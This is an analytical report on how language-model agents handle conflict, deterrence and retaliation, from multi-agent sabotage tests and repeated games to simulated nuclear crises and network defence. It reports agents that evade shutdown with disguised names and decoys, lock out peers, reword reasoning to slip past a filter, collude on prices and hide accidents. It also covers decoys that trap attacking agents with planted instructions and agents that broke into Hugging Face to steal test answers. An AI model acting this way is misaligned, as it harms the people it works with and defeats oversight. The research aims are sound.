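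In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised in shared files, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly," and added that its peers had acted with integrity.

### How much the truces show

No agent in this test was hostile at the start. Each was carrying out its instructions and began to defend itself because it wrongly assumed the others were hostile. This fits Jervis's spiral model, in which one side's precautions look to the other like preparations for an attack. Once the sabotage began, every agent had real evidence that the others were harming it on purpose. Stopping at the first sign of trouble to find out who else was using the machine would have delayed an agent by only a few minutes.

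The disguises made the conflict harder to end because they hid who had done what. If the Rust agent's program looks like the TypeScript agent's, the Go agent may retaliate against an agent that did nothing. Such retaliation deters nobody, and contrite tit for tat fails when players can't agree on who was at fault.

A run also counts as a truce no matter how much damage came first. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, later let them back in, and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked others out before resolving the conflict productively, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. A lockout is easy to undo, so it may do less harm than hours of mutual sabotage. But it lets whichever agent acts first decide the outcome, and in these runs that agent had misjudged why the others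 were interfering.

Some truces left users without what they had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the three versions performed and let the winner keep the program. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but were likely to favour Rust. The other two agents lost and dropped their users' instructions. None of the users had asked for a contest, and they might have preferred another language for reasons a performance test doesn't measure, such as what their staff can maintain. It would have been better to stop and ask the users, as agents did in other runs.

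The 98% figure measures how often copies of Mythos 5 make peace with each other in one particular dispute, so it is little evidence of how the models would deal with a truly hostile agent. Because all three agents were copies with the same kind of task, each could guess the others' motives by considering its own. Every offer of a truce came from an agent with an ordinary job to finish, whereas a hostile agent could accept a truce, wait for the others to remove their defences, and then attack.

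The researchers based the test on behaviour they had seen in real use, and a similar conflict has arisen by accident. In a Hacker News thread on the *System Card* for Mythos 5, Anthropic's account of the model's abilities and risks, a reader quotes a passage about agents solving maths problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started several agents in the same folder, where they had to share files and a usage limit. Many shut down the agents they shared with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves by using disguised names and decoys. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was stopping them because of words in their reasoning, so they changed their vocabulary. According to the passage, Anthropic had observed this only once. The model involved was the same one that almost always reached a truce in the staged test.

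### When identical agents want the same thing

Agents can also harm each other without attacking. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. If this happened on the cluster, the forecaster's agent would struggle to distinguish it from a deliberate attempt to flood its queue with junk jobs. Retaliating with more requests would make the shortage worse.

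The researchers say failures like this happen because the agents are similar. People in the same situation often do different things, but copies of a model with similar instructions tend to make the same choice. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

If two tit-for-tat players defect in the same round, they both keep defecting, while two players using win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation in the next round. An owner who runs many copies of one agent may therefore need a rule for recovering from simultaneous defections as well as one for responding to attacks.

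Similar agents can also cooperate at other people's expense, so an agent that makes peace easily with its rivals may harm its customers. The researchers had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

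Agents running some newer models avoid conflict by working separately. In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents were asked to build a computer game together over 12 hours. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but completed few of them, because the changes often clashed and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high completion rate with a good deal of shared work. On the cluster, the two firms could likewise prevent cancellations by never lending each other machines, but they would lose the benefits of sharing.

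### Grudges and forgiveness

Repeated games measure more exactly how a model responds to defection. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got 0. One opponent was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against it, OpenAI's GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine.

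This looks like the grim trigger, but it also gave GPT-4 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have scored by forgiving the program at once. The program scored 10 instead of 82. After the first couple of rounds, GPT-4 was exploiting its partner rather than defending itself. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 beforehand that the program would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds.

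GPT-4's defections probably weren't caused by knowing when the game would end, since it played no differently in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue. It also remained unforgiving when they renamed the moves, reordered them or put the game inside a story.

GPT-4 began to cooperate again when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. An earlier version of the study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), reports that this happened in round 3. A designer may therefore be able to make an agent more forgiving by telling it that errors happen, which is true of any real network, but an attacker could use the same statement as an excuse. In games with 195 people, asking GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own slightly increased mutual cooperation but didn't significantly change the people's scores.

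In the games between models, GPT-4, released in 2023, had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, instead asked models to explain each move before making it. They ran seven tournaments with the standard payoffs, using small models from OpenAI, Google and, in the last tournament, Anthropic. Most opponents followed fixed rules such as tit for tat and grim trigger. After each of a tournament's five phases, the more successful players gained copies at the expense of the less successful ones.

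In the last tournament, the three companies' models played against each other, against a program that tried to work out its opponent's strategy, and against a player that moved at random. Each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round. The first three columns of figures show how often each model cooperated after different outcomes.

| Model | After being exploited | After exploiting the other player | After mutual defection | Retaliations per defection | Constant defector's average |
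|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 63% | 65% | 40% | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 47% | 32% | 16% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 9% | 16% | 15% | 5.7 | 1.6 |

The last two columns are estimates based on those percentages. Here a, c and b are the chances of cooperating in the first three columns, in that order. If an opponent defects once and then cooperates, the model retaliates (1 − a)/c times on average, assuming the game doesn't end first. Against a constant defector, the model cooperates in b/(1 − a + b) of rounds, and the defector gets 5 points in those rounds and 1 in the rest. These estimates are rough because they assume that a model treats every opponent alike.

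On these figures, Claude 3 Haiku is too forgiving to deter exploitation, because a player that always defects would average slightly more against it than the 3 points it could get by cooperating. Gemini 2.5 Flash deters exploitation but would answer a single mistake with nearly six defections. GPT-4o mini would hold a constant defector well below 3 points and still return to cooperation fairly quickly after a mistake.

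However, this middle course didn't win the tournament. Each type of player started with four copies. Gemini and the strategy-guessing program finished with six each, Claude with five, GPT-4o mini with three, and the random player with none. The tournament ran only once and included no player that always defected, so it is weak evidence about which model defends itself best.

GPT-4o mini did much worse in a tournament where each game had a 75% chance of ending after every round. It cooperated on 96% of its moves and had died out by the third phase, while Gemini cooperated on 2% and grew from two of the 24 players to 16. The discount factor was therefore 0.25, well below the 0.5 that the grim trigger needs to deter a self-interested opponent. Retaliating more wouldn't have saved GPT-4o mini, because most games ended before it could respond. Its mistake was to keep cooperating with opponents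 that had no reason to reciprocate. In one explanation, it noted the 75% chance that the game would end and still chose to cooperate to build trust.

The same model can also behave quite differently from one tournament to another. With a 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini cooperated after being exploited 16% of the time when most of its opponents were fixed rules, but 47% of the time in the last tournament. In a version that kept bringing back a random player, its rate was 23%, and Gemini's rose from 3% to 11%. Forgiving more when some defections are random makes sense. But an opponent that has seen the model in one setting can't be sure how it will retaliate in another, which weakens its threats. The maker's name isn't a reliable guide either, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini both come from OpenAI, and one never forgave while the other often did. (The two studies used different payoffs and instructions,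 which may explain some of the difference.)

### Retaliation that stopped

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested whether an agent based on Google's Gemini Pro would stop retaliating after an opponent made amends. Two players each chose a quantity to produce. A player that produced x when the total was X earned x(15 − X), so each player's output reduced what the other earned. Each would produce 5 and earn 25 if both acted selfishly, but would earn about 28.1 if both produced only 3.75.

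Two agents each started with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, and the other followed two rounds later. By the fifth round, both were producing 3.75. The researchers then took control of the second player and raised its output to 5.625, the most profitable way to betray a partner that stays at 3.75. In response, the remaining agent raised its output to 5. In the next round, the researchers cut the second player's output to 2.5, less than its cooperative share, and the agent went back to 3.75.

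| Situation | Agent's output | Opponent's output | Agent earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Betrayal with no response | 3.75 | 5.625 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Retaliation | 5 | 5.625 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| Opponent makes amends | 3.75 | 2.5 | 32.8 | 21.9 |

The agent retaliated mildly, by returning to the selfish level of output, and stopped as soon as the opponent accepted a loss. The retaliation left the opponent with less than it would have earned by cooperating, and gave the agent only 0.1 points less than its most profitable reply. Farrell and Maskin's punishment for the prisoner's dilemma works in much the same way. An opponent couldn't profit by repeatedly betraying the agent and making amends, because it loses 6.3 points by making amends and gains only 3.5 from a betrayal, even if the agent doesn't retaliate.

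This is one sequence of moves against a scripted opponent, so it shows that such an agent can retaliate in proportion but not how reliably it does so. The opponent also gave something up to apologise, and its apology was easy to recognise. A promise to behave might have had a different effect, especially if the opponent had broken earlier ones. The agents' instructions may also have affected the result. In a related game, Yao and colleagues told the agents to match an opponent's cooperation and punish exploitation. If the agents in this game had similar instructions, their behaviour is better evidence of how well they follow a rule than of what they would do without one.

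The cooperation also had limits. Near the end of a game with a known last round, an agent began to produce more, and in the last round it maximised its own earnings. In larger groups, agents cooperated when they could see what each player did but behaved erratically when they could see only the total, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their earnings. On the cluster, an agent that sees only how busy the machines are might do worse than one that can see who is using them.

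### Trusting an invader

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) found language models making the opposite mistake and failing to defend themselves at all. *Welfare Diplomacy* adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. Players normally try to conquer the map, but in this version a player's yearly score is the number of supply centres it holds (territories that support military units) minus the number of units it keeps. Disarming therefore raises a player's score but makes it easier to invade.

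Mukobi and colleagues proved that on a simplified map with at least six players, everyone can disarm early without giving anyone a reason to attack. This works only if the others would rearm and take enough territory from an attacker to make the attack unprofitable. Players must believe this threat of joint retaliation, but nobody has to carry it out if everyone keeps to the plan.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 scored fairly well when copies of the same model played all seven powers. An exploiter then took the place of one player. It behaved like the GPT-4 players at first, then switched to a program trained for conquest once the others had ten or fewer units left or three years of the game had passed. After it had taken more than ten supply centres, or when two years remained, it disarmed and collected points. A single exploiter was able to gain at the others' expense.

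The models often left territory undefended when an attack was likely, and kept disarming when their neighbours were clearly aggressive. They also failed to organise a joint defence. Mukobi and colleagues call them "extremely dovish and credulous", because they kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had begun to attack. The games were expensive to run, so the study had only five per condition, and it tested each choice of exploiter only once.

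Later tests suggest that overtrust hasn't disappeared, though they use different tasks. One example is GPT-4o mini's collapse in the 75% tournament. A more recent one is an experiment on lying in Anthropic's study. A Claude agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of the situation, and one lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar when it contradicted the honest scouts. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

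Newer models did better at this than older ones. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The scout followed a script and didn't try to build trust before lying, so an agent that passes the test might still believe a more careful deceiver, such as the exploiter in Welfare Diplomacy, which behaved peacefully until its neighbours were weak.

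Making agents more suspicious of every unusual claim would help them catch more liars, but they would also ignore more honest agents with important information. In a related experiment, the researchers divided facts among four agents so that the facts they all shared favoured the wrong choice, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. To succeed, an agent had to speak up against the apparent consensus, and the others had to believe it. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

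The same model can be too trusting in one situation and too suspicious in another. The Sonnet models were easy to deceive in the test with the scouts, yet Sonnet 4.6 was also among the worst at ending the fight over the shared program. The agent in the scout test relied on sources that the researchers had given it, whereas in the fight it had to explain an interruption by a stranger and assumed the worst. The forecaster's agent could make both mistakes in one night, by believing a false message about why its job had stopped and then retaliating against the wrong firm.

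## How do language models handle deterrence in simulated crises between states?

Researchers have mostly studied how language models make and answer threats by simulating crises between countries. Each model plays or advises a national leader. It reads a description of the crisis and picks from a list of actions, which may range from surrender to nuclear war. If the simulation lasts more than one turn, the model then learns what the other side did and chooses again. The researchers rank the actions by severity, so they can measure escalation as a move to more severe actions.

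*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential early study that Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran in 2024. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model ran eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent and nuclear actions were rare.

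Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Both 2024 studies used models that are long out of date.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

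Payne, who had earlier run prisoner's dilemma tournaments with Alloui-Cros, wanted longer contests in which models could build reputations. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

The two sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It chose from 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (nuclear war against cities). The models saw a description of each option but not its score. Payne counted an announcement as matching the action if their scores were within 50 points.

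The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 games had deadlines between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Limited nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat to strike cities (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
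|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side took an action rated 450 or higher in 20 of the 21 games, and one rated 850 or higher in 16. Payne describes any action rated 450 or higher as nuclear use, but two of those actions, rated 850 and 950, only threaten an attack on cities. Some of the nuclear use Payne describes may therefore have been threats.

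All-out war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 twice chose a less severe action, which a random accident built into Payne's game then raised to 1,000, the value for all-out war. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals still count these accidental escalations as the model's actions. Payne explains this in his text, but the totals alone are misleading. GPT-5.2 was still hardly restrained in these games. It had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes (small strikes on military targets) in one and a final warning before an attack on cities in the other.

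The models almost never backed down. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to where they had been before the crisis, which they did 45 times.

### Did the threats work?

Payne found 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent chose a less severe action on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). After the other 208, it stayed at the same level or escalated. Nuclear actions did no better. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of actions scored 125 or more, and after only four of 28 actions scored 450 or more. (Payne's main text gives 18% for this last group, which would be five of 28.)

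These figures probably understate how well deterrence worked. If one side threatens to retaliate against any further advance and the other side stays where it is, the threat has succeeded, but Payne counts it as a failure. His measure is closer to what strategists call compellence, using a threat to make an opponent stop or undo something it is already doing. He also gives no comparable figure for turns that followed no threat, so it isn't clear whether the threats made opponents more likely to back down, less likely, or neither.

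GPT-5.2 issued 241 conditional threats and often failed to act on them. In games without a deadline, it lost all four matches against other models. Its opponents trusted its announcements but had learned to expect restraint, so they kept escalating. Claude issued only 34 conditional threats and was more likely to act on them. Yet opponents de-escalated on the turn after its threats 29% of the time, hardly more often than after GPT-5.2's (27%). If following through helped Claude, it did so through the reputation Claude built over a whole game.

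Claude's announcements were also less reliable when more was at stake. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but between 200 and 500 points, where the nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An opponent that judged Claude by its conduct in minor disputes would have underestimated how far it would go in a major one.

GPT-5.2 was far less restrained in games with a deadline. It won six of its eight deadline games and reached 450 in all of them, compared with one in six of its games without a deadline. In one deadline game, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered multiple nuclear strikes on turn 19. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2 seldom carried out its threats and had predicted a conventional attack.

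Players that found each other's threats credible could also escalate to nuclear use. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished the game in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, so the results illustrate that mutual credibility can lead to either escalation or restraint, but they don't measure how often it leads to each.

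The accidents in Payne's games are the closest match to the dispute on the cluster. Whenever a model chose an action scored 125 or more, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. The game disclosed the accident only to the side that had it. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's instructions prompted models to consider telling the opponent, but none did, and some saw an advantage in letting the opponent think they were reckless. Opponents generally took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

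In Anthropic's experiment with the shared program, by contrast, many agents explained themselves and apologised. They had less reason to hide a mistake because none of them gained territory by frightening the others.

### How much of the escalation comes from the game?

Payne's scoring rule rewards escalation. A side gains territory if it chooses a more severe action than its opponent, and loses territory if it backs down while its opponent presses on. Nuclear fighting uses up a player's forces, but the deaths it would cause don't affect who wins. In the game between two copies of Claude, one was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened to strike cities while the other chose a milder nuclear threat, and it won. The models couldn't see the options' scores, but they could see territory change hands.

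Some of the scenarios' stories also encourage escalation. In one, each player reads that its opponent is about to launch a nuclear attack, that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation", and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". In another, each player reads that defeat would destroy its government and that it must consider all options. Both scenarios have deadlines, so it is hard to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. Payne acknowledges this but thinks deadlines mattered, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. GPT-5.2 also reached 450 in the two deadline scenarios that don't threaten national destruction, which is consistent with his view.

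Payne also answers the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. Each model played both countries, and its style stayed much the same whichever it led. The three models also behaved very differently, although they had the same descriptions. This is good evidence that the models differ, but they all played under the same scoring rule, so it doesn't show how much any of them would escalate in a game that rewarded something else.

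In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had language models lead two nuclear powers in a border dispute. The models could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. When they set their own goals, they avoided war, though they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

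League and Dawson suggest that goals, rather than the models' dispositions, may cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and they point out that their games differed from Payne's in both the list of actions and the goals, so they can't say which difference mattered. To find out, they propose a few hundred runs with a single model, changing each separately.

Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie conclude that we can learn about language models from these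 games, but very little about how people would act in a nuclear crisis.

The two explanations are compatible. A model may have learned that a country trying to beat a rival should escalate, and may behave quite differently without that goal. Anyone deploying an agent can change its goal more easily than what the model has learned.

### Asking models for advice

When a model advises a leader instead of acting itself, a person can reject its advice, and the model doesn't have to deal with the opponent's response. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of advice from eight models. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country was asking and how the question described the danger. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

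In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

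The models' answers often varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, this happened on 42% of questions. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real policies, since countries differ in when they threaten to use nuclear weapons. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

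To check whether their list of options had forced models into answers they wouldn't otherwise have given, Jensen and colleagues reran a sample with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, but most of the alternatives they proposed across all topics were close to an option already listed, often with conditions attached. The list therefore probably didn't cause the nuclear threats, though it left out useful steps such as asking for more information.

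*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested something closer to exploitation than deterrence. A model advised a country called Alpha on its last move against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. A nuclear launch would guarantee victory. The model faced this choice in three scenarios: Alpha was losing, level with Beta, or already sure to win. Touchent tested nine models in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination.

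When Alpha was sure to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English but in none in Japanese. When the sides were level, its launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese, but when Alpha was losing, only from 97% to 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese only when Alpha was sure to win (13% of runs, down from 53% in English). Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

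The language in which the model reasoned mattered most. When Alpha was already winning and the prompt was in English, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and in 37% if told to reason in Japanese. In the main English test, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs in which its reasoning used moral terms, such as "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 in which it didn't. This doesn't prove that the moral reasoning changed the decision, because the model produced both together.

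Switching to Japanese is not a dependable safeguard, since it did not help most models. The instruction to reason in English matters more to a designer because it raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%. A coherent agent shouldn't change its policy in response to an instruction that changes nothing about the conflict.

Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore show how models act when told they are playing a game, which is a reason not to treat them as predictions of the advice models would give in a real crisis. Refusals may also offer little protection, because a user might get an answer by describing a real decision as a game.

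GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Test | What the rate measures | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, advice on one decision | Answers that recommend nuclear use | Under 2% |
| Payne, no deadline | Games with an action scored 450 or more | 17% |
| Payne, deadline | Games with an action scored 450 or more | 100% |
| Touchent, last move of a board game in English | Runs with a nuclear launch | 100% |

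Part of the gap arises because one study counts whole games and another counts single answers, and a long game gives a model many chances to reach the threshold. In Payne's tournament, the three models took only 28 actions scored 450 or more before the final turn of a game, fewer than one in 20 of their decisions before that turn. But the difference in counting can't explain the gap between the first and last rows, which both count single decisions. Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation in an uncertain crisis, while Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win and gave it a move that would win without risk.

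### Can users reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter tested two simple changes in a version of Rivera and colleagues' simulation, using the small open model Mistral-7B. They scored each country's actions from −2 (for steps such as starting peace talks) to 60 (for a nuclear attack) and ran each version ten times.

The first change was to the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The second added fewer than 50 words to the model's instructions.

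| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | n/a |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation reduced conflict far more than giving it facts about escalation. The instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, though these were already rare, with about six across the ten original runs. Conflict still grew over the 14 days in every version. On the last day, the average escalation score was 11.1 without any change, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction.

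Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, given such easy gains. They chose a small model with little safety training because they expected it to be harder to control than the larger ones that governments would use. That is a reasonable guess, but only tests on other models could confirm it.

A more serious limitation for self-defence is that the score measures only escalation, so a country that gave in to every demand would score very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether countries achieved their goals. All eight countries also ran on the same model with the same instructions, so none of them faced an aggressive outsider. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 lost every match against another model in games without a deadline because of its restraint, which suggests what could happen against such an opponent.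 An instruction to de-escalate still needs to be tested against an opponent that hasn't received it.

### What applies to agents acting for their owners

The rates of nuclear use are almost no help in predicting how often the forecaster's agent would cancel the studio's jobs. In Payne's game, one side could gain territory only if the other lost it, and the two countries had no higher authority to appeal to. On the cluster, both firms lose the benefits of lending if they feud, and their agents can call the operator.

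The way models handled accidents is more worrying because the same problem can arise without nuclear weapons. An agent whose clean-up rule accidentally cancels another agent's job knows the cause when its victim doesn't, just as Payne's players did. If the two are competing for a scarce resource, the agent may keep quiet, and the victim may assume the cancellation was deliberate. An owner could address this by requiring the agent to report its faults immediately, rather than letting it decide whether reporting is to its advantage.

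Deadlines are also common in ordinary work. A studio agent that has shared machines peacefully for months may act differently when a film is due at six in the morning. Its owner should test it when it is about to fail at its task, and in different languages and wordings. Otherwise, neither the owner nor the other agents can know whether it follows the same policy in all these conditions.

Inconsistent answers matter more for an agent that acts than for an adviser, because nobody compares the agent's first answer with others before it acts. But its owner can automate that comparison. Suppose a model wrongly chooses to retaliate in 20% of runs when the evidence points to an accident, and rightly chooses to in 80% when the evidence points to an attack. If the agent asks the model five times and follows the majority, and the errors are independent, it will retaliate after about 6% of apparent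 accidents and 94% of apparent attacks. Both its threats and its restraint become more reliable. Taking the majority can't correct a model that makes the same mistake in most runs.

Payne's list of options also left out the safest kind of response, which is simply to make an attack less likely to succeed, as locking a job does. Every option on the list put pressure on the opponent, gave something up or returned to the starting position. The results therefore don't show whether the models would have chosen this kind of defence over hitting back.

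## Can an AI system protect a computer network without striking back?

On a computer network, a victim can often make an attack fail without doing anything to the attacker. The table lists the main kinds of defence, starting with those that affect the attacker least. A decoy is a fake file, password or server that no legitimate user has a reason to use.

| Measure | Effect on the attacker | Who suffers if the defender is mistaken |
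|---|---|---|
| Repairing a flaw or isolating a machine | Its method of attack stops working | The defender's own users, while the machine is offline |
| Revoking access | Its stolen passwords or keys stop working | Anyone who was using them legitimately |
| Setting decoys | It wastes time and gives itself away | Almost nobody |
| Disrupting its tools inside the defender's network | Its programs stop and it loses work | The owner of a harmless program that looked like an attack |
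| Acting on a machine that someone else owns | It may lose its base, its data or its own computer | The machine's owner and everyone who relies on it |

An agent that starts with the mildest measure that could work can usually undo its mistakes. For example, it can put a wrongly isolated machine back online in minutes. If it mistakenly attacks a stranger's server, it may not be able to repair the damage, and the stranger may have an agent that retaliates.

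### Where denial ends and retaliation begins

Repairs, revoked access and decoys are forms of denial, and the attacker loses only the effort it put in. Stopping an attacker's programs inside one's own network is also denial. If the studio's agent has left a program that keeps canceling jobs on the forecaster's machines, the forecaster's agent can delete it, because the studio had no right to run it there.

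Suppose the forecaster's agent instead logs in to the studio's machines and deletes a program there. If it does this only to stop the cancellations, it isn't retaliating in the strict sense of punishing the studio. But the security dilemma applies here too, because the studio's agent can't tell whether the intruder is there to remove one program or to wreck the film. A designer should therefore restrict a defensive agent to acting within its own network, whatever its purpose.

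A defence can also start inside the network and do damage outside it. In 2024, Dario Pasquini and colleagues built Mantis, a system that sets decoys for attacking AI agents. Language models can mistake text they read for instructions, so a defender can plant text in a decoy that misdirects the agent. In its passive form, which is pure denial, Mantis kept the agent busy exploring worthless files. The active form went beyond denial by tricking the agent into running a command that gave the defender access to the attacker's computer. Both forms usually worked in tests against the language models of the time.

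### What AI defenders can do

Decoys suit an agent that wants to avoid escalation, because they affect only someone who is already where they shouldn't be. Suppose the forecaster's agent hides one real password file among nine fakes that look the same. An intruder that opens the files in random order has a 10% chance of opening the real one first, and on average opens four or five fakes before the real one. Each fake it opens is strong evidence of an intrusion, so the forecaster's agent can revoke access without guessing at anyone's motives.

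Planted instructions are less dependable, since an attacker can build its agent to ignore them, but many agents still have this kind of weakness. In *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, Pasquini and Bazyli studied ten popular AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. They tried to attack each agent from the system it was testing and found design flaws that the agents shared.

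Defenders' agents have weaknesses too. AI Now Institute's *Friendly Fire*, published in July 2026, demonstrated that an attacker can take an AI agent used for defence and turn it against its own user. This is another reason to keep a defending agent on the defender's own network, because an agent that pursues an attacker onto the attacker's machine has to read whatever the attacker has planted there.

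AI can also help with the less dramatic measures. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) bases its case for defensive AI partly on a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found and patched software flaws automatically. Nouri calls for "AI that can fight back", but his examples all involve detecting or blocking something, such as hidden code at an electricity substation or an order for dangerous DNA. He adds that these systems need protection from tampering, since they would sit deep inside critical infrastructure.

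AI systems can also find attacks that existing alarms have missed. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that continuously reviews security incidents, looks for gaps in the account of what happened, and writes new detections to fill them. The agent helps defenders see what is happening on their own network without acting against the attacker.

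### How Hugging Face responded to an intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test of hacking skill, according to its technical timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The company recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days.

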